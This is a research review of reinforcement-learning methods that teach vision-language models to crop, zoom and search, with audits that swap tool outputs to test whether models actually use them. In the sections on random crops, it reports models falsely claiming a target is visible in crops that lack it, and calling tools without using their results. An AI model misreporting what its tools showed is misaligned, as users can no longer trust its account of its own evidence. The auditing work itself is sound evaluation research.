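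In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, used this method to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to crop without showing it any examples. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 256 questions. In each attempt it can answer at once or give the coordinates of a box. If it gives a box, it receives the crop, continues reasoning and may crop again.
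2. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct answer and another for correct formatting. A correct answer earns a bonus if the model cropped at least once on the way.
3. An algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward *r* gets an "advantage" of (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

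Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training reinforces everything the model wrote in a right attempt, including the coordinates of a crop that contributed nothing to the answer. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

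Zheng and colleagues therefore removed questions that the base model always or never answered correctly. For questions about fine detail, they kept only those that the correct crop made solvable. In early trials without these measures and the bonus, the model rarely zoomed in and often chose poor regions when it did. In the final version, the model cropped ineffectively at the start of training, then often and well, and finally more selectively. After 80 rounds, its V\* score rose from the base model's 71.2% to 90.1%, and its HR-Bench 8K score rose from 65.3% to 72.6%.

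Later tests found a much smaller rise on V\*, of 7 or 8 points compared with 19 in the original. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, measured 75.5% for the base model and 83.3% for DeepEyes, averaged over 32 runs. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, measured 78.5% and 85.6%.

### Mini-o3 and longer searches

DeepEyes uses its tool about once per question on HR-Bench 4K, which is not enough for a search that has to try several places. When Lai and colleagues tried to teach the same base model longer searches by reinforcement learning alone, it kept giving short answers. So they first trained it to reproduce example searches. To make these, they wrote six demonstrations, had an existing model imitate them on new questions, and kept about 6,000 of the resulting searches that ended in a correct answer.

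Reinforcement learning followed, with a limit of six turns. Each turn ends in a crop or an answer. Many of the training questions came from VisualProbe, a new dataset with small targets and many similar-looking objects.

Early in training, more than 20% of attempts ran out of turns or context. GRPO would normally give these attempts zero reward, which teaches the model to answer early even when a longer search might have succeeded. Lai and colleagues instead used what they call over-turn masking, which sets the advantage of unfinished attempts to zero so that these attempts have no effect on training.

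At test time they raised the limit. Accuracy on the hardest VisualProbe questions kept rising as the limit grew from 4 turns through 8, 16 and 24 to 32. Lai and colleagues present the curve as a graph and report 48.0% for Mini-o3 in their main results, against 35.1% for DeepEyes. The number of turns behind each correct answer gives an idea of the curve's shape:

| Turns used | Share of correct answers without masking (%) | Share with masking (%) |
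|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| 4–7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| 8–15 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 16–23 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 24–31 | 0 | 0.1 |

If a lower turn limit did nothing except cut off longer searches, a limit of 7 turns would lower Mini-o3's score from 48 points to about 41, and a limit of 15 would lower it to about 47. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes well before 32 turns.

Lai and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time, with images limited to 1 million pixels:

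| Version | Accuracy on hard questions (%) | Average turns per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| No hard questions in reinforcement learning | 35.8 | 4.8 |
| No masking | 32.2 | 3.0 |
| No example searches | 25.4 | 1.0 |

Image size also affected the score. The model's context holds only 32,000 tokens, so large images leave room for few turns. With images of up to 12 million pixels, the model averaged one turn and scored 36.1%. It scored 48.0% with a limit of 2 million pixels and 36.4% with a limit of half a million. Because the researchers shrank larger images to fit the limit, some of the crops restore detail that the shrinking had removed.

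It is less clear whether a limit of six turns is enough in training. Lai and colleagues write that cutting the limit from 16 turns to 6 shortened training from ten days to about three with negligible loss of accuracy. But in their direct comparison of 6 and 12 turns, the model allowed 12 turns learned more slowly but ended up more accurate.

Mini-o3 scored 24 points higher than its base model on the hard questions. The turn curve shows that more turns help a model trained to use them, but those turns add written reasoning as well as crops. Measuring how much of the 24 points comes from the tool would require testing the trained model without it.

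### Testing each stage with and without the tool

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. The reward depended only on the final answer. They tested both models on V\*, HR-Bench and VisualProbe at the start and after every 80 updates, up to 1,600.

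Let *W*(*t*) be a model's accuracy with the tool after *t* updates, and *N*(*t*) its accuracy without it. Ma and colleagues define:

- the **tool-induced gap**, *G*(*t*) = *W*(*t*) − *N*(*t*), which is the tool gain at that stage
- the **tool-free drift**, *f*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) − *N*(0), which is how much the model has improved without the tool
- the **tool-induced drift**, Δ(*t*) = *G*(*t*) − *G*(0), which is how much the tool gain has changed.

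It follows that *W*(*t*) − *W*(0) = *f*(*t*) + Δ(*t*). To summarise a whole training run, they add up the absolute size of each drift over time and calculate the tool's share:

*S* = ∫|Δ| / (∫|*f*| + ∫|Δ|)

The share, *S*, was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change was in what the models could do without the tool. Because the formula uses absolute values, *S* doesn't show whether the tool gain grew or shrank. It grew for Qwen2.5-VL but shrank for Qwen3-VL, which improved faster without the tool than with it. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that the tool supplied 22% of its improvement.

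Average accuracy without the tool rose by about 15 points in both models. Ma and colleagues also repeated the training with no tool at all, and the models ended at almost the same level:

| Model | No-tool accuracy before training (%) | After training with the tool (%) | After training without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |

Practice on suitable questions, with rewards for correct answers, was evidently enough to produce this improvement.

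Ma and colleagues then split the tool gain into four parts. "Call gain" comes from questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and right after calling it. "Call harm" comes from questions that it gets right without the tool and wrong after calling it. A model's answers can also change when it has access to the tool but doesn't call it, perhaps because the tool's description in the prompt affects its reasoning. "Schema gain" comes from the answers this corrects, and "schema harm" from those it spoils. If calls fix 12 questions in 100 and spoil 5, while access without a call fixes 2 and spoils 3, the tool gain is 12 + 2 − 5 − 3 = 6 percentage points.

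During training, harm fell in both models. Call gain levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and fell in Qwen3-VL. This is partly because better models make fewer mistakes that a crop could fix. But crops also became little better at helping the models answer the questions they still got wrong without them.

Qwen2.5-VL didn't crop the image at all on 271 of 370 questions that it got wrong before and after training, with and without the tool. In a sample of 100 of those 271, it should have cropped on 82. On the other 99 questions, it cropped the wrong place 52 times, misread a good crop 37 times, and cropped a target that was still too hard to make out 10 times. A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL crop more, which increased both call gain and call harm.

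In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated DeepEyes' training and found a similar pattern. The model's V\* score without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, although it was trained with the tool. By the end of training, it reported the target as visible in every first crop, even when the crop had missed it. In their tests, the released versions of DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and a similar model called CodeV all called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but it raised their accuracy by at most 3 points.

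Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are the cause. If a model can answer a question without zooming, it can earn the reward without reading the crop, and the number of such questions grows as the model improves. They therefore tested the current model repeatedly during training and used only questions it answered more accurately when given the correct crop along with the image. They also rewarded the model for answering correctly without the tool when it could do so reliably. The resulting model scored 90.1% on V\*, up from 78.5% for its base, and correctly judged whether a crop contained the target 94.5% of the time.

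### Text in place of the returned image

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model that never sees its crops. In their method, TextCall, the model writes its reasoning and the code for a crop as usual, but gets back only a short note saying that the image output was skipped. This happens in both training and testing, so the model never learns to expect an image.

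They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 example searches, one with returned images and one with the note. The table compares these copies with the untrained model answering directly, in percent:

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct answer | Trained with images | Trained with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 80.6 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 68.6 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
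| MME-RealWorld | 61.4 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 75.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 84.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| PixmoCount | 64.8 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| MMStar | 62.8 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| BLINK | 54.5 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| ChartQA | 86.4 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| CharXiv | 22.0 | 39.8 | 41.9 |

The text version did better on eight of the 11 benchmarks. It also did better on eight in a smaller experiment with 9,500 examples. On V\*, it took 2.9 seconds per question instead of 4.1.

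Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the crop arrives, which states where to look and what to look for. To test this, they gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 of the training questions. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with the first piece of reasoning and the crop code instead of the image. However, the model that wrote that reasoning had already seen the whole image, so the reasoning may have included part of the answer.

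The comparison with the untrained model is a bigger problem for the conclusion. The model trained with images outscored the untrained model's direct answers on only one of eleven benchmarks, CharXiv, which consists of scientific charts, so on the other ten there was no gain for the crops to explain. Training mostly taught the model to cope with the tool format, since the untrained model scored 62.8% on V\* when it had to use tools. CharXiv is better evidence for the conclusion, because training raised the score there by about 18 points with images and 20 with text.

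Shao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to both copies. The copy with images stopped using tools by step 300, while the text copy still called them on 75% of questions. If a model answers more accurately without a tool, training that rewards correct answers tends to reduce its use of that tool. The researchers limit their claims to current training data and benchmarks, and they used one base model and one training run per condition.

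### Training the benefit into a single pass

If a crop only makes existing detail easier to use, training might teach a model to use that detail without cropping. Wei and colleagues tried to do this in four steps:

1. Software picks out small regions that contain objects, each covering less than a tenth of an image.
2. Large "teacher" models see only the enlarged region, write questions about it and answer them. Questions on which the teachers' answers disagree are dropped.
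3. The researchers draw a box around the region on the full image, so that it is clear which object each question is about.
4. A smaller "student" model practises answering from the full image, with rewards for matching the teachers' answers.

At test time there is no box and no tool. After training on 74,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher in a single pass than the original model did with its official tools:

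| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | V\* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Original, with tools | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 |
| Trained, no tools | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 |

The trained model was also about ten times as fast as the versions with tools. But those versions didn't have the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show whether crops would still help the trained model. On ZoomBench, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues built with the same method, the trained model scored 58.1% from full images and 73.4% from the correct crops. That gap of 15 points was down from 25 before training.

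*SelfThinker* (Chen and Huang, 2026) uses ThinkMorph-7B, a model that can also draw. Given a problem, the model sketches several helper images, such as a maze with a path marked on it. The method measures how much seeing each sketch raises the log-probability of the correct answer. It keeps the best sketch if that sketch raises the log-probability more than nearly all of a set of sketches made for other problems. One copy of the model then acts as the teacher and sees both the problem and the sketch. The student sees only the problem and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities.

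On 1,092 visual-search problems, the original model scored 45.9% with the helper image and 39.7% without it. The trained model scored 99.0% and 98.9%, so high that the helper image could hardly add anything. The problems also seem to come from the training set, since the separate test set had only 500. A version trained only on mazes is better evidence. It scored 92.9% on the same problems with or without the helper image.

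The helper images explain only part of the improvement. Training raised the average score across seven other benchmarks from 52.7% to 64.0% when the teacher saw a sketch, to 61.8% when the teacher saw random noise instead, and to 60.7% when the teacher saw no second image. The 64.0% was the best of 13 training runs, which averaged 62.4%. Part of the gain came from the trained model finishing its answers, whereas the original model often stopped where it would normally have drawn a picture.

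### Why a higher score after training is not a tool gain

Developers of tool-using models often compare the trained model with its tool to the base model without one. In Ma and colleagues' terms, after *T* updates this difference is

*W*(*T*) − *N*(0) = *f*(*T*) + *G*(*T*)

Only *G*(*T*) is the tool gain. The rest is improvement that the model keeps when the tool is gone. Wei and colleagues' tests of DeepEyes provide all the numbers needed to separate them:

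| Benchmark | Base, no tool (%) | DeepEyes, no tool (%) | DeepEyes, tool (%) | Total rise | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 78.5 | 81.2 | 85.6 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.6 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 67.9 | 69.9 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The split depends on the test set-up, since Zhao and colleagues found that the tool slightly lowered DeepEyes' score on V\*. In both sets of tests, though, the tool's effect is far smaller than the 19-point rise in the original paper.

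Training can succeed and still leave a small tool gain. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL's tool gain shrank because the model learned to answer more questions without tools.

### How far the results apply to larger models

The trained models in these experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all belong to the Qwen family. Most of the experiments tested only cropping, on benchmarks where the best current models already score above 90%. The gains from tools were small, but frontier models can gain much more on harder tests. On VisualNeedle, cropping raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 40 points but didn't help DeepEyes.

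The experiments also provide little evidence about other tools. Measuring a chart with code requires exact calculation, which a model may not be able to reproduce in a single pass. Wei and colleagues say that training can't replace web search, and that the same can apply to zooming when software has shrunk the image. They trained their own models on full-resolution images.

Larger models also leave some visible detail unused, so training could improve their single-pass answers too. On ZoomBench, providing the correct crop raised GPT-5.1's score from 47.2% to 70.1% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 59.3% to 78.3%. Such training may have contributed to Claude Fable 5.2's improvement on charts without tools. Finding out would require testing successive versions from a single training run with and without tools, and usually only the developer has access to those versions.

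## What happens when the tool's output is replaced

A model's improvement when given a tool doesn't show whether it used what the tool returned. One way to check is to return a different picture when the model requests a crop. VisualNeedle did this with two commercial models, and most of the gain disappeared. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a similar test of six open models, three of which barely reacted on V\*.

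The six were DeepEyes, Mini-o3, Pixel-Reasoner and Thyme, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Thyme is the one that crops by writing code. The questions came from V\*, the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of 1,919 questions about high-resolution images. Wang and colleagues made three interventions:

- They took the tool away.
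- They replaced every crop in a run with a random one.
- They replaced a single crop and kept everything before it the same.

### Three routes to an answer

Wang and colleagues describe a run as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. The image and the question can affect the answer by three routes. The model may answer directly from the whole image. It may request a crop and answer from what the crop shows. Or the request itself may affect the answer, whatever the crop shows, because a model that writes that it will zoom in to confirm a guess may become more confident in that guess.

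One DeepEyes run illustrates the last route. The model was asked what a glove was made of. It suggested rubber and requested a closer view to confirm this, but the experimenters returned random coloured pixels instead. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber.

### Taking the tool away

The first intervention measures the ordinary tool gain. These are the results in percentage points:

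| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 3.6 | −0.4 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Thyme | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 6.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 11.7 | −3.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

Mini-o3 gained most on VisualProbe, where it scored 33.7% without the tool. On V\* it already scored 82.3% without the tool, so a crop could correct far fewer answers.

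Some of these gains may come from the prompt. For the runs without tools, Wang and colleagues replaced each model's usual instructions with a general request to reason step by step. A model trained with one set of instructions may do slightly worse with another, even on questions where it wouldn't have used the tool.

### Random crops

In the second intervention, each model could request crops, but it always received a crop of the same shape from a random place in the image. The experimenters made the swap during the run, so the model could react to a wrong crop by asking for another. They decided against replaying old runs with random crops because the reasoning in those runs already reflected the real ones.

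The results on V\* were:

| Model | Accuracy, real crops (%) | Accuracy, random crops (%) | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

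DeepEyes cropped about once per question, and replacing the crops changed its score by the equivalent of one question in 191. Thyme's score also changed little, but this is weaker evidence that it ignores crops, because it made only about one tool call for every ten questions and so had few crops to replace. The effect on Pixel-Reasoner depended on the benchmark. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, its score fell from 64.4% to 49.3%, below its score without the tool.

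A model's description of a crop can also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues, who repeated DeepEyes' training, replaced the first crop on V\* questions with one that contained the target or one that did not. DeepEyes wrote that the target was visible in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it, and Pixel-Reasoner did so in 56.9%. CodeV wrote that the target was not visible in 87.9% of the crops that contained it, although its training had rewarded it for cropping the right place.

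### Running out of turns

Mini-o3 scored 23.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score this low is possible because many runs ended without an answer, which Wang and colleagues counted as wrong. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't show what it had requested. In one run it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and would try a different box. But each new request returned another random crop, and the limit was 12 calls. Mini-o3 reached that limit in 84.8% of its runs, and the two Qwen3-VL models did so in 50% to 59%. Mini-o3 may be especially prone to reaching the limit because its training didn't penalise unfinished searches.

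To separate this effect from the others, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a forced answer. When a model reached the limit, they told it that it could make no more calls and had to answer. The V\* scores, in percent, were:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
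| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

Forcing an answer recovered about two-thirds of the loss for the Qwen3-VL models but only a fifth of it for Mini-o3.

Wang and colleagues take the remaining loss as evidence that the models had been using information from the real crops. This is probably right, but it can't explain the whole loss. The models had the full image throughout, and with no crops they scored 82% to 84%. If random crops had only deprived them of useful ones, their scores should have fallen to about that level. They fell 11 to 46 points below it, so the wrong crops, or the long series of failed attempts, must also have done harm. The random-crop test shows that these models respond to their crops, but the drop in scores is much larger than the benefit of good crops.

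The kind of replacement also matters. With black rectangles, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In one such run, it output an apology for a problem with the image display and answered from the original picture. Mini-o3 scored even lower with black rectangles than with random crops, at 13.6%. A score that low is not typical of models that crop, since the newer models that VisualNeedle tested on V\* still answered most questions correctly when every crop was black.

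Models may also rely more on their own text than on the crops. Shao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing the crops with noise lowered accuracy on V\* by 0.5 points, while corrupting the model's text lowered it by 13 points.

### Visual Evidence Gain

In the third intervention, Wang and colleagues changed one crop at a time. At a chosen point in a run, they inserted the marker that opens the model's answer and read the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated the gap

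*g* = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

which runs from −1 to 1. They measured *g* before a call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop, averaging over three random crops. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the extra rise in the gap that the real crop produces:

VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_random − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_random

Suppose that before a call, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and the strongest wrong option 0.30, a gap of 0.10. With the real crop, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70. With a random crop, they become 0.50 and 0.25, a gap of 0.25. The real crop raised the gap by 0.60. The random crop raised it by 0.15, which is the effect of making the call and receiving any crop at all. VEG is the difference between the two increases, 0.45.

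The averages on V\* were:

| Model | Rise with real crop | Rise with random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56 |

A random crop moved DeepEyes 87% as far towards the correct answer as the real crop did. Part of this movement may come from how the gap was measured. A model that is about to crop may not be ready to answer, so forcing it to answer could make the first reading too low. *When Should a VLM Look?* acknowledges this problem with a similar measure. VEG itself avoids the problem because the first reading cancels out.

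Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when the gap was already above 0.95, and these had almost no effect. Its other calls had an average VEG of 0.55. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, its average VEG was −0.20, meaning the real crops left it further from the right answer than random ones would have.

With Mini-o3, VEG fell from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 on the fourth and later calls. VEG measures only a crop's immediate effect on the answer, so the later crops may still have been useful. For example, a crop that rules out one shelf can leave the answer probabilities unchanged but lead the model to look at the right shelf next.

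### How many runs used the tool well

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort runs into four groups:

- **No call:** the model never used the tool.
- **Calling without looking:** the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helped, but the model kept cropping after the gap had passed 0.95, or it reached the call limit.
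- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

The tool gain is then the sum, over the four groups, of each group's share of runs multiplied by its average gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated runs contributed 20.9% × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The other groups lost 0.8 points between them, which left a total gain of 6.9 after rounding. For the four models that Wang and colleagues analysed this way on V\*, the results were:

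| Model | No call (%) | Calling without looking (%) | Looking without planning (%) | Calibrated (%) | Tool gain | Points from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

A minority of runs therefore used the tool well, and these runs accounted for most of any gain. Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool-use, because a higher average score suggests that crops help more widely than they do. In about 58% of the runs that called the tool without using its output, the model had written its eventual answer before the first crop, compared with 28% of the calibrated runs. On HR-Bench 4K, calibrated runs again accounted for most of the gain for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B.

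The pattern is much clearer for Qwen3-VL-8B than for Mini-o3. Mini-o3's calibrated runs gained 7.3 points on average, but its other runs with tool calls gained 5.5 to 5.9. The calibrated group accounted for 60% of Mini-o3's gain largely because it contained 45% of the runs. The numbers are also small, since 3.3 points on V\* is about six questions.

The sorting probably exaggerates how concentrated the gain is in runs with a helpful crop. VEG is positive when a crop moves the model towards the correct answer, so these runs are by definition more likely to end correctly. Some concentration would appear even if crops moved the answers at random. Mini-o3's calibrated share also depends on the 0.95 cut-off. It becomes 33% with a cut-off of 0.80 and 52% with 0.99, although the calibrated runs still contribute a gain in both cases.

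### Finding questions that need no tool

A simpler way to find redundant calls is to check whether the model can answer without them. In November 2026, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, ran Qwen3-VL-8B on each question five times with a crop tool and five times without. They sorted the questions by the number of correct answers:

| Group | Correct with tool | Correct without tool | Runs that called the tool |
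|---|---|---|---|
| Tool not needed | 4–5 | 4–5 | Any number |
| Tool helps | 4–5 | 0–2 | 3–5 |
| Too hard | 0–1 | 0–1 | Any number |
| Tool hurts | 0–2 | 4–5 | 3–5 |
| Unclear | All other cases | | |

The model didn't need the tool on 67.5% of HR-Bench 4K questions and 62.8% of V\* questions. On VisualProbe it didn't need the tool on only 19.6%, but another 54.6% were too hard with or without it. On each of the seven benchmarks, the tool clearly helped with at most 12.4% of questions.

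That last figure makes tools look less useful than they are. None of the V\* questions fell into the "tool helps" group, yet in the same paper the tool raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on V\* from 74.9% to 84.3%. The improvement probably came from questions in the "unclear" group, which includes any question that goes from three correct answers to five. The groups also depend on the model. When Mini-o3 did the runs with tools, 12.0% of V\* questions fell into the "tool helps" group.

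### What redundant calls cost, and what training saved

Shao and colleagues measured about half a second of extra processing for each image a tool returned, on top of the time the model needs to write the request. *When Should a VLM Look?* reports that Mini-o3 averages 7.3 seconds and 2.5 tool calls per V\* question. It classes 40.7% of those calls as spurious, along with 87.4% of DeepEyes' calls. A call counts as spurious unless the real crop raises the right answer's score by more than a small margin over both answering immediately and receiving random patches.

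Zhao, Wang and Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B to make fewer redundant calls. Their method takes the text that the model wrote after a crop and calculates how much more probable that text is with the real crop than with three random ones. If the difference is small, the text probably didn't depend on the crop. Unlike VEG, this check doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it is only a rough guide. Given one call that Gemini 3 Flash had labelled necessary and one labelled redundant, it ranked them correctly 77% of the time on VisualProbe and 64% on ZoomBench, compared with 50% by chance.

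During training, the method compares correct attempts at the same question and favours those with fewer redundant calls. On questions that need no tool, every call counts against the attempt. The average number of calls per question was 0.99, compared with 1.13 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, a 12.4% reduction, while accuracy stayed about the same (68.0% and 68.1%). That is about one fewer call for every seven questions, which at half a second per image saves less than a tenth of a second per question.

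After the training, the model still made 0.97 calls on average on questions that needed no tool, down from 1.10. A harsher version, which treated every call as redundant, reduced this to 0.27 with almost no loss of accuracy on those questions. But it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 70.7% on questions where the tool helps. The milder version's clearest benefit was to raise accuracy from 47.6% to 61.5% on questions where the tool hurts.

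### Are final-answer rewards to blame?

Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the poor tool use comes from rewarding only the final answer, since a correct answer then gets the same reward whether or not the model used the crop. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *TACO* and reward a tool call when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Wang and colleagues trained no models, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

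*When Should a VLM Look?*, which appeared a month later, reports such runs. All the models started from the same checkpoint, which had learned to crop by imitating example searches, and practised on the same questions:

| Training | Spurious calls on V\* (%) | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Example searches only | 88.2 | 65.0 |
| Then rewards for the final answer | 82.1 | 68.9 |
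| Then rewards in the style of *TACO* | 62.9 | 71.6 |
| Then rewards for calls that were needed and used | 31.4 | 76.1 |

The choice of reward clearly matters, but rewarding only the final answer didn't cause the spurious calls in this experiment. The model's calls were already mostly spurious before reinforcement learning began, and this reward reduced them slightly without correcting the problem.

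The drop to 31.4% is partly a result of the training itself, because the reward used the same two comparisons that define a spurious call. A separate accuracy test gives better evidence. The experimenters stopped each run either just before or after its first crop and had the model answer. On V\*, the model trained with the new reward scored 6.8 points higher after the crop than before it, while the model trained only on final answers scored 1.1 points lower.

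Zhao and colleagues' research on false claims about crops also suggests that rewards aren't the whole explanation. One version of their model, trained with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting, claimed to see a missing target in 7.4% of crops. Another version, which had the more elaborate reward but skipped the initial 1,000 worked examples, made the false claim in 96.3% of crops. The examples a model first learns from and the questions it practises on may matter as much as the reward.

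### Larger models and other tools

The audited models, like those in the training experiments, are small and come from the Qwen family. Researchers can't calculate VEG for most commercial models because it requires the probabilities the model assigns to each option at chosen points in a run. The random-crop test only requires control over what the tool returns. In VisualNeedle's version, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better with the crops it requested than with random ones. Those questions were much harder to answer from the whole image than most of V\*'s, so the crops had more to contribute. The finding that most calls do little may therefore hold for small models on easy benchmarks but not for the best models on hard ones.

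The audit also covers only cropping. Wang and colleagues suggest extending it by having a tool that reads text return text from another part of the image, or having a tool that locates objects return a box in the wrong place. In a similar test, code that measures charts could return the height of a different bar, and the experimenter could check whether the model's answer changes to match.

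## Experiments that add web search

A web search can give a model facts that no crop of the image could show. It also lets the model check a guess, for example by comparing the harbour in a photo with published pictures of the harbour it named.

There are several kinds of search tool. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of general web browsing with images, gives models a text search, an image search that takes a written query, a reverse image search that takes a picture, a page reader and a crop tool. A text search needs words to start from, such as the name on a shop sign. A reverse image search can identify a building that the model doesn't recognise.

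Photo geolocation, or working out where a photo was taken, is a convenient test of search because researchers can measure the error in kilometres. They usually report the share of photos that a model places within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the right spot. These distances correspond roughly to street, city, region, country and continent.

### GeoVista: search and zoom in a small model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVista*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use a zoom tool and a text search that returns up to ten results. They first trained the model to imitate about 2,000 example runs, then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 images. The reward was 1 for the right country, 2 for the right state or province and 4 for the right city.

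The test set, GeoBench, has 512 photos, 512 street panoramas and 108 satellite images. It leaves out famous landmarks and scenes with no clue to their location, such as close-ups of food. These are some of the results:

| Model | Right city (%) | Within 3 km (%) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 64.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 58.1 | 1.7 |
| GeoVista | 72.7 | 52.8 | 2.4 |
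| GPT-5 | 67.1 | 55.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.6 | 29.3 | 2,210 |
| DeepEyes | 30.6 | 26.9 | 5,175 |
| Mini-o3 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 13,044 |

The other open models had the same search and zoom tools as GeoVista, so access to search alone doesn't explain its lead. Much of that lead may come from the geography GeoVista learned from the practice images. Wang and colleagues removed stages of training one at a time but never removed a tool. The median error rose to 55 km without the example runs, to 11 km without reinforcement learning and to 4 km when only the right city earned a reward. These results show that the training worked, but they don't measure how much the tools helped.

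### SpotAgent: removing one tool at a time

In *SpotAgent*, Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to use zoom, text search and a Google Maps service that turns a place name into coordinates. They also ran an experiment with these tools removed. Their main test was Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 photos from Flickr. In 59% of runs the model used only the map service, which suggests that it had already recognised the place and needed just the coordinates.

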